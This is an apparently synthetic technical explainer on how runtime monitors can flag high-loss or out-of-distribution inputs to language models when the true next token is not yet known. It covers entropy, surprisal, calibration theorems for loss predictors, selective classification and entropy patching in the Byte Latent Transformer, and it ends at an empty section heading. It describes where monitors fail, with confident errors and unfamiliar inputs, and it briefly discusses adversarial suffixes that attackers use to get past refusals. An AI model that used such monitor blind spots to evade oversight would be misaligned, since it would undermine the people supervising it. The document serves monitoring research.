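# Detecting high-loss and out-of-distribution inputs to language models without the true next token

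## Why a running monitor cannot use the loss on the true next byte

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During training the text already exists, so developers can measure how badly the model predicts by its loss, which is calculated from the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A monitor is separate software that watches the deployed model as it runs and decides whether to let it continue, pass the input to a stronger model or call in a person. It is meant to detect inputs on which the model predicts badly and inputs unlike the training data. A monitor that has to act before the next token exists cannot compute the loss on that token, so most research on the problem is a search for substitutes.

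### Tokens, loss and entropy

Most models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some instead read bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, and a plain English letter takes one byte. The argument below applies to both. After each token, the model computes the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. This computation is a forward pass, and *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, measures computation in forward passes. A system writes text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again.

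The true next token is the one that actually follows in the text, whatever the model predicted. If the model gave it probability p, the loss at that position, also called surprisal, is −log p. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so the loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 3 bits when p is 1/8, and about 10 bits when p is 1/1000. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token over a stretch of text. An average loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the same as for guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

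Entropy also averages surprisals, but it weights them by the model's own probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where y runs over the vocabulary. No true token appears in the formula, so a system can compute entropy as soon as the model has made its prediction. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. It peaks at log n when all n tokens are equally likely, a result with a short derivation in *Distribution Prompting* (2025). For 256 byte values the peak is 8 bits.

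An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike some reference data, usually the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) found little agreement on a formal definition, and the reference data vary from study to study. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the data from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to one job, as its reference.

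To test a detector, researchers give it a mix of ordinary inputs and inputs it should catch. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random input it should catch above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a detector with a good AUROC needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Arora and colleagues also report the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD ones.

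One way to score a position is −p(true next byte), the negative of the probability that the model gave to the byte that came next. This is an oracle signal, meaning a score that requires the true next byte. It ranks single positions in the same order as the loss, −log p, because both scores fall as p rises. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC.

The probability score, −p, and the loss can rank inputs differently once they are averaged over several positions. Suppose the model gave two true bytes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The probability score averages −0.50 and the loss averages 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, the averages are −0.52 and 2.17 bits. The uneven pair is therefore less suspicious than the even pair under the probability score but more suspicious under the loss, because the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, while −p never rises above zero. Anyone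 describing a detector that scores whole documents therefore has to state which of the two it averages.

### When there is a true token to score

Whether a system can compute the loss depends on where the text comes from and when it arrives.

The loss is easy to compute on text the system has already received. A 500-token prompt contains the true next token for every position except the last, and a single forward pass gives the model's predicted distributions at all positions. The model has to make that pass anyway to answer, so an operator who can read the probabilities can get the loss with almost no extra computation. The loss on each prediction can be computed only once the next token arrives, but this one-step delay doesn't matter for a monitor that screens the whole prompt before the system sends any answer.

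Loss on received text can also carry information that entropy lacks. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* examines adversarial suffixes, which are machine-generated strings that attackers append to harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. It compares surprisal with entropy token by token, using GPT-2, a small, old model. In normal text the two rise and fall together, but in the suffixes surprisal is very high even where entropy is low. On a scale where a uniform guess over the vocabulary scores 1, entropy centred on about 0.6 for both the requests and the suffixes, so entropy alone would hardly have distinguished them. Surprisal was near 0.4 in the requests and 0.9 in the suffixes.

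Just after the last received token, the monitor must decide whether to trust the model's distribution for the next one, but there is no true token to compare it with because nobody has written one. Access to all of the model's weights and activations does not help, since the token is not inside the model. A benchmark file already contains the next token, which makes it easy to forget that a deployed system has no such file.

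The model's own output looks like a way out, since once the system has drawn a token there is something to score. But the token came from the model's distribution p and from nowhere else. Systems draw tokens at some temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution beforehand; at temperature 1 they draw from the raw probabilities. The expected surprisal of a token drawn at temperature 1 is

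Σ p(y) · [−log p(y)] = H(p),

which is the entropy again. A monitor that swaps the entropy for the surprisal of the drawn token gets the same number on average, with random error on top. The error can be large. If the model puts 0.99 on one byte and 0.01 on another, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the drawn byte scores 0.01 bits ninety-nine times in a hundred and 6.64 bits the other time, a standard deviation of 0.66 bits around a mean of 0.08. The draw depends on p and on chance, so it cannot reveal how p differs from the truth.

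Sampling at other temperatures changes the recorded surprisal without adding information. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a system that always picks the most likely token records a surprisal of 0.74 bits, while the entropy is 0.97 bits. Both figures can be calculated before the token is chosen. Outside information enters only when something outside the model supplies text, such as a tool result or a user's reply, and that text then counts as received. A second model can also score the output. Its surprisal gives new information about how the two models differ, but there is still no true token to compare against.

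Over a long answer the random error averages out, but the mean surprisal of the answer may still differ from the loss the model would have had on real text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this difference in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They gave base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, of human-written stories (along with the story's prompt) and of solutions to programming problems. The models wrote continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. For each step, the researchers compared the average surprisal of what the model wrote with its average loss on what the human had written.

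On the human text, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly. On the generated text, the surprisal was well above that loss, and the gap widened as the text went on. The usual explanation is that the model samples an odd token, which enters the context and makes everything after it harder to predict. Larger models barely narrowed the gap on prose, where it shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05; on code the exponent was about −0.3. Braverman and colleagues had measured the same drift in an older recurrent network and in GPT-2, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). Ahmed and Singh (2026) restate a worst-case bound from that work in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, but the bound is too loose to rule anything out, even for a model whose error per token shrinks in proportion to the length of the text.

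Cao and colleagues also tried the usual remedies, lower temperatures and instruction tuning. Both reduced the surprisal of generated text but raised the loss on human text. Some of the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy for their loss. So the surprisal of an answer can overestimate or underestimate the loss, depending on the answer's length and how the developer tuned the model.

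In some products, the true continuation arrives later. For example, a phone keyboard suggests a word, and a moment later the user types one. The operator can then compute the loss on the typed word, average it by day or by source, and watch for drift, which is a lasting change in the incoming text or in how well the model fits it. A rise in average loss is a reason to retrain the model or tighten a threshold for later inputs, but it comes too late to withhold a suggestion the user has already seen. These logs also need careful interpretation, because when a user accepts a suggestion, the model's own token is recorded as the true one.

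### What the loss is made of

The loss would be an imperfect guide to error even if it arrived on time. To see why, fix a context and let p* be the true distribution of the next token, the frequencies one would find if the same context could recur many times. The expected loss of a model that predicts p is −Σ p*(y) log p(y). Adding and subtracting the term Σ p*(y) log p*(y) gives

expected loss = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y) + Σ p*(y) log [p*(y) / p(y)] = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

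H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(p*‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. Ahmed and Singh describe it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode text from one distribution with a code built for the other. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the split of the loss into these two terms as an exact identity. A bigger model or more data can lower only the KL term, so no amount of training can bring the expected loss below H(p*).

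A monitor that reads entropy has H(p), which is neither of these terms. Subtracting it from the expected loss leaves

expected loss − H(p) = Σ [p*(y) − p(y)] · [−log p(y)].

Entropy underestimates the expected loss when tokens to which the model gave little probability are more likely than it predicted, and overestimates it when they are less likely. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-outcome form of this identity for a wide class of losses and takes the model's own entropy as the baseline that any other estimate of loss has to beat.

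Some small cases show how the quantities move. All figures are in bits.

| Case | True entropy H(p*) | Divergence KL(p*‖p) | Expected loss | Model's entropy H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice between two bytes, predicted correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One certain byte, predicted as a fair choice between two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One certain byte given 0.01, with 0.99 on a wrong byte | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
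| Uniformly random bytes, predicted perfectly | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the fair choice, no model could do better, yet this one still loses 1 bit every time. A model also loses 1 bit every time if the next byte is certain but it splits its probability evenly between that byte and another. Loss and entropy are the same in both cases, although the first model is perfect and the second has missed everything there was to learn. Gollakota and colleagues call p = 1/2 a blind spot because both outcomes give the same loss there, so the expected loss equals the entropy whatever the true probabilities are.

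The most worrying case for a monitor is the one where the model puts 0.99 probability on the wrong byte. The entropy is very low, at 0.08 bits, but the loss is 6.64 bits. A garbled quotation can produce this pattern. In an example from *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, the text reads "in a galaxy somewhat far away", and "somewhat" stands out sharply in a plot of surprisal. An entropy monitor would not raise an alarm before that word arrives.

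On uniformly random bytes, as in a well-encrypted file, the model correctly assigns a probability of 1/256 to each value. Its loss is still 8 bits per byte, higher than in the confidently wrong case.

The table shows expected values, which an offline experimenter does not have either. Each context in a real text normally occurs once, with one continuation, so the measured loss is a single draw, and one high loss is weak evidence of a mistake. For example, if two bytes have true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that assigns them exactly those probabilities is perfect, but its measured loss is 0.15 bits 90% of the time and 3.32 bits the other 10%.

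We cannot simply subtract H(p*) either, because it has to be estimated. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted curves to the loss of increasingly large models and took the level where each curve flattens as an estimate of the irreducible part. This works if a model of unlimited size, trained on unlimited data, would match the true distribution exactly. The method gave usable figures for small images and videos, but no meaningful estimate for natural language. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a central value of about 0.46 bits per byte for recent web text, with a range from 0.38 to 0.48, and names this uncertainty as the most important limitation of its results. All of these figures are averages over a corpus. To estimate the KL part in a single context, Ravanbakhsh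 and colleagues substitute a stronger reference model for the true distribution, so the size of their estimates depends on which reference model they choose.

There is some support for using entropy as an estimate of average loss. A model is fully calibrated if, across all the contexts where it gives the same next-token probabilities, a token given 70% follows in 70% of them, and likewise for every other token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average loss of such a model equals its average entropy. To test how close real models come to full calibration, they fitted corrections to the output probabilities of 45 public base models. The corrections reduced the loss on fresh text by less than 0.34%. This sets only a lower limit on the calibration error, since a better correction might find more, but it is consistent with base models having an average entropy close to their average loss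 on ordinary web text.

Calibration alone is not enough for a monitor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of tokens is fully calibrated. Its entropy is the same at every position, so it cannot distinguish hard positions from easy ones. A calibrated model is also wrong one time in a hundred when it gives a byte probability 0.99, and at those positions the entropy is low and the loss is high. Finally, a match over web text does not guarantee a match on the small share of unusual inputs that the monitor is meant to catch.

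### High loss and unfamiliar text

High loss and OOD are different properties, and random bytes can have the same loss whether or not they are OOD. If the training data contained many encrypted files, another encrypted file is familiar, but its loss is still 8 bits per byte. The same file would be OOD if the training data contained none, and a model that happens to predict uniformly would still have a loss of 8 bits per byte.

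The link also fails in the other direction, because text can be both strange and easy to predict. Arora and colleagues found that repetition greatly raises the probability that a language model gives to a text, whether or not the text resembles the reference data. In the adversarial-suffix post, some attack prompts contained twenty exclamation marks in a row as a placeholder for the machine-generated string. Few people write like that, yet these prompts had perplexities of roughly 10 to 20, while ordinary question prompts clustered between 20 and 50.

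Arora and colleagues tested how well true-token loss detects different kinds of OOD text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on one dataset, computed its perplexity on complete texts from that dataset and from another, and measured how well the perplexity separated the two. With Yelp business reviews as the reference and short movie reviews as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.989. With the five most frequent categories of a news site as the reference and the remaining 36 as the OOD set, it was 0.602, not far above chance. Although the loss used every true token in both tests, it easily detected a change of style and setting but mostly missed new topics in the same house style. On the news task, the confidence of a classifier trained on the five familiar categories did better, with an AUROC of 0.789.

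The same experiments show that OOD inputs don't always lead to more errors, though the errors measured were a classifier's, not a language model's. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative movie reviews was 93.8% accurate on movie reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews. Perplexity distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.987. A monitor that stopped every Yelp review would have been a nearly perfect OOD detector, but the reviews it stopped would have been no more likely to be misclassified than the movie reviews it let through.

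So even the exact loss on the true next token is an imperfect indicator of whether an input is unlike the training data.

### Where the oracle score belongs

Researchers working on stored text always have the true next token, so they can use the loss. Its most obvious use is offline evaluation, such as comparing two models on the same held-out documents or finding the kinds of text on which a model does worst.

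The loss can also serve as a training label. A developer runs the model over stored text, records the loss at each position, and trains a second, smaller model to estimate that loss from information available at runtime, such as the model's probabilities or internal states. The second model needs the true tokens only during training. For binary classification, Gollakota and colleagues prove that such a loss predictor can improve on the model's own entropy only if it also reveals a flaw in the model's calibration.

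The oracle score's meaning as a reference point depends on how the experimenter labelled the positive cases. If a study calls a position "high-loss" when its measured loss exceeds 4 bits, the oracle score has an AUROC of exactly 1.0 because the labels are defined by that same score, so the figure only marks the top of the scale. If the labels come from elsewhere, such as membership in an OOD dataset, the oracle score can fall well short of 1.0, and a deployable signal may beat it.

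A method called an "oracle" also doesn't necessarily give an upper bound on performance, because it may use its privileged information poorly. Arora and colleagues use the term for a simple word-count classifier trained on examples of the same OOD data it has to detect. They meant it to estimate the best achievable result, but on the news categories it scored 0.720, below the 0.789 of ordinary classifier confidence.

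A researcher can mistakenly report the oracle's score as a monitor's performance without any bad faith. Standard evaluation code loads a document, shifts it by one place to line up each prediction with its true next token, and returns a loss for every position. A detector that takes those losses as input is using tokens that a running monitor would not have seen yet. A researcher can check for this by keeping the text up to the moment of decision, replacing the token after it, and recomputing the score for that moment. If the score changes, a running monitor could not have used it. In the case with 0.99 on the wrong byte, the oracle's score would drop from 6.64 bits to 0.01 if the wrong byte had followed. The entropy, the only one of these scores that a running monitor could have had, would stay at 0.08 bits.

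## When a trained predictor can estimate loss better than the model's own entropy

Training a second model to estimate loss requires labelled data and maintenance, while entropy can be computed from each prediction with almost no extra work. The second model is worth training only if it estimates the true loss more accurately than entropy does, and Gollakota and colleagues link that improvement to flaws in the original model's calibration.

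### What a loss predictor can read

In their setting, each input x has a label y that is 0 or 1, and the base model outputs p(x), its probability that y is 1. The true probability is p*(x). For a language model, y might record whether the top-ranked token is the true next token. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss. Surprisal and the squared loss (y − p)² are proper.

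A loss predictor is a function that estimates the base model's expected loss on an input from features of that input. A developer fits it by ordinary regression on labelled examples and evaluates it by its mean squared error against the actual losses.

The baseline is the self-entropy estimate, which is what the base model's expected loss at x would be if labels followed its probabilities. This estimate depends only on p(x), so it needs no fitting. For squared loss it is p(1 − p). For surprisal it is the Shannon entropy, as Gollakota and colleagues note, so an entropy monitor already uses it. The advantage of a loss predictor is the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate minus that of the predictor, so a positive advantage means the trained predictor estimates loss more accurately.

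Gollakota and colleagues classify loss predictors by how much information they can access. They distinguish three levels and divide the third, which includes a representation, by where that representation comes from.

| Access | What the loss predictor reads | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The base model's probabilities | Entropy, or a curve fitted to it |
| Input | The probabilities and the input | A small classifier that also reads the prompt |
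| Representation, internal | The above, plus values the base model computes on the way to its answer | A probe on hidden states |
| Representation, external | The above, plus features from another source | An embedding from a different model |

A powerful enough loss predictor could recompute a hidden state from the input by running the base model itself, so the hidden state would give it no new information. Hidden states are useful to probes because probes are far smaller than the model and could not do that computation. External features can add information that is not in the model's input. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital uses a model that another organisation trained on X-rays, and also has the doctor's observations and the patient's history.

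A probe on a middle layer may also lack the final probabilities, which determine the entropy. Unless the developer supplies them as an extra input, the probe can do worse than entropy, which needs no training.

### Why overall calibration is not enough

Every proper loss has a concave function H, whose value H(p) is the self-entropy, such that

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) · H′(p).

The slope H′(p) equals ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p), the difference between the loss when the label is 1 and the loss when it is 0. Averaging over the label at a fixed input gives the expected loss:

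L(p*; p) = H(p) + (p* − p) · H′(p).

Self-entropy therefore differs from the expected loss by the error in the probability, p* − p, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the outcome, H′(p). A loss predictor that corrects this difference must have learned something about the sign of p* − p.

Calibration does not rule this out, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much.

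A loss predictor can benefit from such a failure. For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to label 1 for every input in two groups of equal size. The label is 1 in all cases in group A and 80% of cases in group B. It is therefore 1 in 90% of cases overall, so the model is calibrated over the two groups combined.

With squared loss, self-entropy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both groups, so it cannot distinguish them. The slope is H′(0.9) = 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, so the expected loss is 0.09 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.01 in group A, where the model is always right, and 0.09 − 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.17 in group B, where it is wrong a fifth of the time. A loss predictor that can distinguish the groups returns these expected losses, while self-entropy is off by 0.08 in each group, so the predictor's advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064.

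Even a perfect loss predictor reduces the mean squared error only from 0.0576 to 0.0512, because the actual loss in group B jumps between 0.01 and 0.81 from one input to the next, and no estimate made beforehand can predict these jumps. A loss predictor can therefore rank the groups perfectly and still improve the squared error only slightly.

The average loss over the two groups is 0.09, equal to the average self-entropy. Comparing averages, as Cao and colleagues did over 5,000 examples per model and dataset, would therefore show no difference here. Such a comparison can show that a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but not whether a probe could estimate loss better than self-entropy does.

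### The theorem and its proof

Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that probabilities match outcomes within many identifiable subgroups as well as overall. Researchers introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness between groups. To measure violations, choose a class C of weight functions c, each of which assigns every input a weight between −1 and 1 using the features available. The multicalibration error is

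MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of |E[(y − p) · c]|.

A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it selects that group, and other weights allow softer divisions. If the weights can depend only on p, the requirement reduces to ordinary calibration.

The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues takes any class F of loss predictors f with outputs between 0 and 1, and builds C from the weights (f − H(p)) · H′(p). It then states that

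½ · max advantage in F ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(max advantage in F′).

F′ is a slightly larger class that also contains mixtures of each f with the self-entropy estimate.

To prove the left side, take a loss predictor with advantage α and let δ be its estimate minus the self-entropy. Expanding the squares gives

advantage = 2E[δ · (ℓ − H(p))] − E[δ²].

The last term can only lower the result, so E[δ · (ℓ − H(p))] is at least α/2. By the identity above, ℓ − H(p) equals (y − p) · H′(p), so the multicalibration error for the weight δ · H′(p) is at least α/2.

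The argument for the right side constructs a loss predictor from a violation. Suppose some correction δ, with values between −1 and 1, satisfies E[(y − p) · δ · H′(p)] = β, where β is positive. Adding β · δ to the self-entropy estimate gives, by the same expansion, an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²], which is at least β² because δ² never exceeds 1. If the new estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping it to that range brings it closer to the losses, which all lie inside.

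In the two-group case, the weights are 0.064 in group A and −0.064 in group B, and the multicalibration error is 0.0064. If F contains only the group-aware predictor, the theorem's lower and upper limits are 0.0032 and 0.08. These limits differ by a factor of 25, so the theorem is more useful for determining whether an advantage exists than for estimating its size.

A weight function that detects a violation also provides a way to repair the model. In the example, the repair changes the probabilities to 1.0 for group A and 0.8 for group B. The average squared loss drops from 0.09 to 0.08, and self-entropy now equals the expected loss in each group, so the loss predictor no longer has an advantage.

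Gollakota and colleagues apply this to networks with two outputs trained together, one for the prediction and one for the loss. After training, either the loss output estimates loss little better than self-entropy does, or the prediction output could still be improved. They consider the first outcome ideal, although the loss output may still have helped during training.

Likewise, if a probe estimates a language model's loss better than entropy does, that is evidence that the model's probabilities do not make full use of its hidden states. The probe can still help an operator who cannot retrain the model, or for whom retraining is too slow or expensive, to deal with the errors the model makes now. Experiments on hidden-state probes are needed to find out whether such errors are large enough for a small probe to detect.

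### Blind spots

Miscalibration helps a loss predictor only where H′(p) is not zero. For both squared loss and surprisal, H′(p) is zero at p = 1/2. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to two equal groups whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. Its probabilities are off by 0.4 everywhere, but its squared loss is 0.25 on every input, which equals its self-entropy.

The signal is weak near the blind spot. If the probability is wrong by 0.1, the expected squared loss changes by 0.02 at p = 0.6 and by 0.08 at p = 0.9. The best possible advantage is the square of that change, so it is 0.0004 at p = 0.6 and sixteen times larger, 0.0064, at p = 0.9.

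The blind spot doesn't matter if the monitor only has to estimate loss, because the estimate is already correct. But a monitor meant to find inputs on which a better model would have lower loss will miss the two groups at 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several proper losses whose blind spots lie at different probabilities. Surprisal over 256 byte values also has a blind spot, at the uniform distribution.

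### Experiments on tabular data

To test the link in practice, Gollakota and colleagues used two public tabular datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They defined 13 subgroups in one and 15 in the other from features such as occupation, education and gender. They measured each base model's calibration error in every subgroup, using a smoothed estimate of the difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They took the largest of these errors as the model's multicalibration error.

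The base models came from six families: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks with three hidden layers. The researchers then trained four kinds of loss predictor on the squared loss: decision trees, boosted trees, support vector regression and neural networks. All four used the input features and the base model's probability.

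The advantage rose with the multicalibration error for every kind of loss predictor they used. They also compared subgroups within each base model, using a neural network as the loss predictor throughout. The advantage was larger in subgroups with worse calibration when the base model was naive Bayes, a support vector machine or a decision tree, but it was negligible even within subgroups when the base model was logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network.

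The experiments measure a slightly different quantity from the one in the theorem, because they use hand-chosen subgroups and ignore the factor H′(p). They therefore test whether ordinary calibration figures predict the advantage, and on these two datasets the figures did. The advantage over neural networks was negligible, so a probe may find little to add when a model is trained well on its task. But this may not hold for language models, because there are far fewer ways to be wrong within subgroups of customer records than of open-ended text, and none of the loss predictors read hidden states.

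### From loss prediction to rejecting inputs

A monitor usually has to accept or reject an input, so a better loss estimate matters only if it changes which inputs pass. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the theorem to study this choice. A selective classifier answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage c is the share of inputs it answers.

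One analysis compares a real classifier with a perfect rejection rule, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a model is right on 80% of inputs, the perfect rule is 100% accurate when it accepts up to 80% of them, and 80/90 = 89% accurate when it accepts 90%. This rule is an oracle because it needs the true labels. The analysis attributes the gap between its accuracy and the real classifier's to five sources: irreducible noise in the labels, limits of the model, errors in ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed data.

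Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the confidence scores do not rank inputs by how likely the model is to be right. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot reduce this error, because the same inputs pass at every coverage. In the two-group case, both groups have a confidence of 0.9, so no function of confidence alone can favour group A, but a loss predictor that distinguishes the groups can.

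Rabanser and Papernot bound the ranking error by √(2 · Adv), where Adv is the largest advantage that any loss predictor in the chosen class achieves. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and self-entropy is one minus the model's confidence. Their proof drops a factor of 1/c, and the bound can fail at low coverage.

Suppose a model has confidence 0.55 on every input, is always right on a tenth of them and is right half the time on the rest. At 10% coverage, a perfect ranking accepts only the reliable tenth and is always right. Ranking by the constant confidence accepts inputs at random and is right 55% of the time, so the ranking error is 0.45. The best possible loss predictor has an advantage, Adv, of 0.0225, for which the published bound gives 0.21, less than the actual error. For a classifier that ranks by self-entropy, keeping the factor 1/c, where c is the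 coverage, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of √(2 · Adv / c). This is 0.67 here, which is valid but much weaker. The difference matters little for a monitor that rejects only the riskiest few percent of inputs, because its coverage is close to 1.

When no loss predictor can beat a classifier's self-entropy, the classifier has little ranking error but can still be far from the oracle, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it is already close. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss and the model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. No loss predictor has any advantage, yet at half coverage the oracle is 100% accurate and the classifier is 50% accurate. That difference comes entirely from irreducible noise, which no deployable signal can remove.

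Rabanser and Papernot tested loss prediction on three image datasets. They trained a classifier on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to fit a small network that predicted mistakes from the classifier's 512 final-layer features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the loss predictor's advantage over ordinary confidence grew considerably during training, and adjusting the softmax temperature did not prevent this. For an ensemble of five classifiers, the advantage stayed near its starting value. On the simpler CIFAR-10, the advantage barely changed for any method. The plots show only the change since the first round of training, so the advantage could be nonzero even where the line is flat.

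Their language-model experiments measured the gap between a confidence score and the perfect rule without training a loss predictor. They used two Gemma 3 models' confidence in the first token of their answers to multiple-choice questions, and averaged the gap over all coverage levels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Much of the gap may therefore come from the questions themselves, and a better probe would not reduce that part.

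### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers two outcomes, but a byte has 256 possible values and a token has many more. Gollakota and colleagues state that many of their results extend to more classes. The left side of the proof extends easily to surprisal, because the difference between surprisal and entropy is a sum of errors in the probabilities, each multiplied by −log p(y). A loss predictor that beats entropy therefore still reveals a calibration error, but the error is spread over the whole vocabulary.

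Surprisal also has no upper limit, whereas the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. Gollakota and colleagues note that cross-entropy requires constraints on the predicted probabilities. If no token can receive a probability below 1/1024, for example, surprisal cannot exceed 10 bits, and dividing it by 10 puts it between 0 and 1. Without a cap, rare events can dominate the regression. A loss of 20 bits where the estimate was 2 adds as much squared error as 324 positions that are each off by 1 bit.

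For a monitor that has to handle unfamiliar inputs, the theorem's most serious restriction is that all its averages are over one fixed distribution. The training examples come from that distribution, and the predictor's advantage is defined on it. The theorem also holds on any new distribution, but checking whether the predictor has an advantage there requires labels from the new distribution.

The loss predictor in the earlier example returns 0.01 for group A and 0.17 for group B, and these estimates stay correct if the mix of the two groups changes. It would fail on a new group C whose features resemble those of group A but whose labels are 1 in only 30% of cases. The base model would still give 0.9 and the loss predictor would return 0.01, while the expected loss would be 0.57. Self-entropy, at 0.09, would also be far too low, but closer. The trained predictor's advantage on group C would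 be about −0.08, more than ten times the size of its original gain.

Rabanser and Papernot treat changed data as a separate term from the ranking error that loss prediction bounds. In their experiments, selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect abstention rule as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily. It also fell short on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system. Abstaining no longer isolated the easy inputs, and the classifiers made confident errors.

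A language model can cause this kind of shift itself. A developer trains a loss predictor on stored human text, but during a long answer the predictor receives contexts that the model wrote. Cao and colleagues measured a growing gap between generated and human text, which shows that the later contexts differ from the training data. These contexts also have no true next tokens, so the developer has no labels for retraining the loss predictor or checking whether it still beats entropy.

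## Next-byte entropy in the Byte Latent Transformer

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a language model from Meta, estimates how hard the next byte is to predict before that byte is known. It contains a large network and several small ones, and it runs the large one only where a small one's next-byte prediction has high entropy. BLT therefore shows how entropy, the simplest deployable signal, works in a real system and where it fails.

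### How BLT decides when to run its large model

A text has several times more bytes than tokens, so running a large model at every byte would take too much compute. The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) groups the bytes into patches of varying length and runs the large model once per patch. A small encoder condenses each patch into a vector, and the large model reads the vectors of all patches so far and outputs a new one. A small decoder then predicts bytes one at a time from that output and the preceding bytes. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the large model has 6.4 billion parameters and the encoder and decoder have 140 million together.

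A separate language model with 100 million parameters, the patcher, decides where patches start. It reads up to 512 preceding bytes and computes a probability for each possible next byte. If H(x_t) is the entropy of its prediction for the byte at position t, BLT starts a patch there when

H(x_t) > θ.

Starting a new patch at byte t ends the previous patch, so the large model can process that patch and give the decoder a new vector before the decoder predicts byte t. Developers set θ on training text to get the average patch size they want. The patch budget is the share of bytes that start a patch, which is 12.5% when patches average 8 bytes.

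The rationale is that some bytes are harder to predict than others. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first byte of the answer is hard to predict, but once the decoder has written "M", the rest of "Mozart" is easier. The large model should therefore run before the "M" and not again until the name is finished.

On four benchmarks, 8-billion-parameter models with entropy patching scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than models that start a patch after each space, a rule that needs no patcher. The space-patching results came from earlier runs that lacked one component of the final design, so the difference may not come entirely from the patching rule.

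### Why the rule cannot look at the true next byte

On training text, a developer could start patches wherever the loss on the true next byte is high, but during generation this rule would be circular. It would need the next byte to decide whether to run the large model, but which byte the decoder writes depends on whether the large model runs.

Pagnoni and colleagues therefore require what they call incremental patching. If f is the function that marks patch starts in a text x, then

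f(x_{<i}) = f(x)_{<i}.

The way the first part of a text is divided into patches must not depend on the text that follows. Entropy-based patching meets this condition because H(x_t) depends only on the bytes before t. Standard tokenization does not, because later characters can change how earlier ones are split.

*Bolmo* (2025), another byte-level model, treats the prompt and the answer differently for this reason. On the prompt, its boundary predictor uses the next byte, which is already available. When generating the answer, the model has to predict each boundary together with the next byte. *SOMBRERO* (2026) uses the true next byte only for measurement. It divides the average surprisal at patch starts by the average over all bytes, and a ratio above 1 means patches tend to start where prediction is hard.

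The condition is easy to break by accident. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a single-author preprint on BLT's patching, describes an early rule for finding word starts that used the byte it was predicting, an error later detected by an automatic test. The project's first BLT experiments also picked the highest-scoring positions within each complete test problem, so later bytes could affect earlier choices. Using thresholds fixed on training problems removed this leak and did not change the conclusions.

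### What later versions changed

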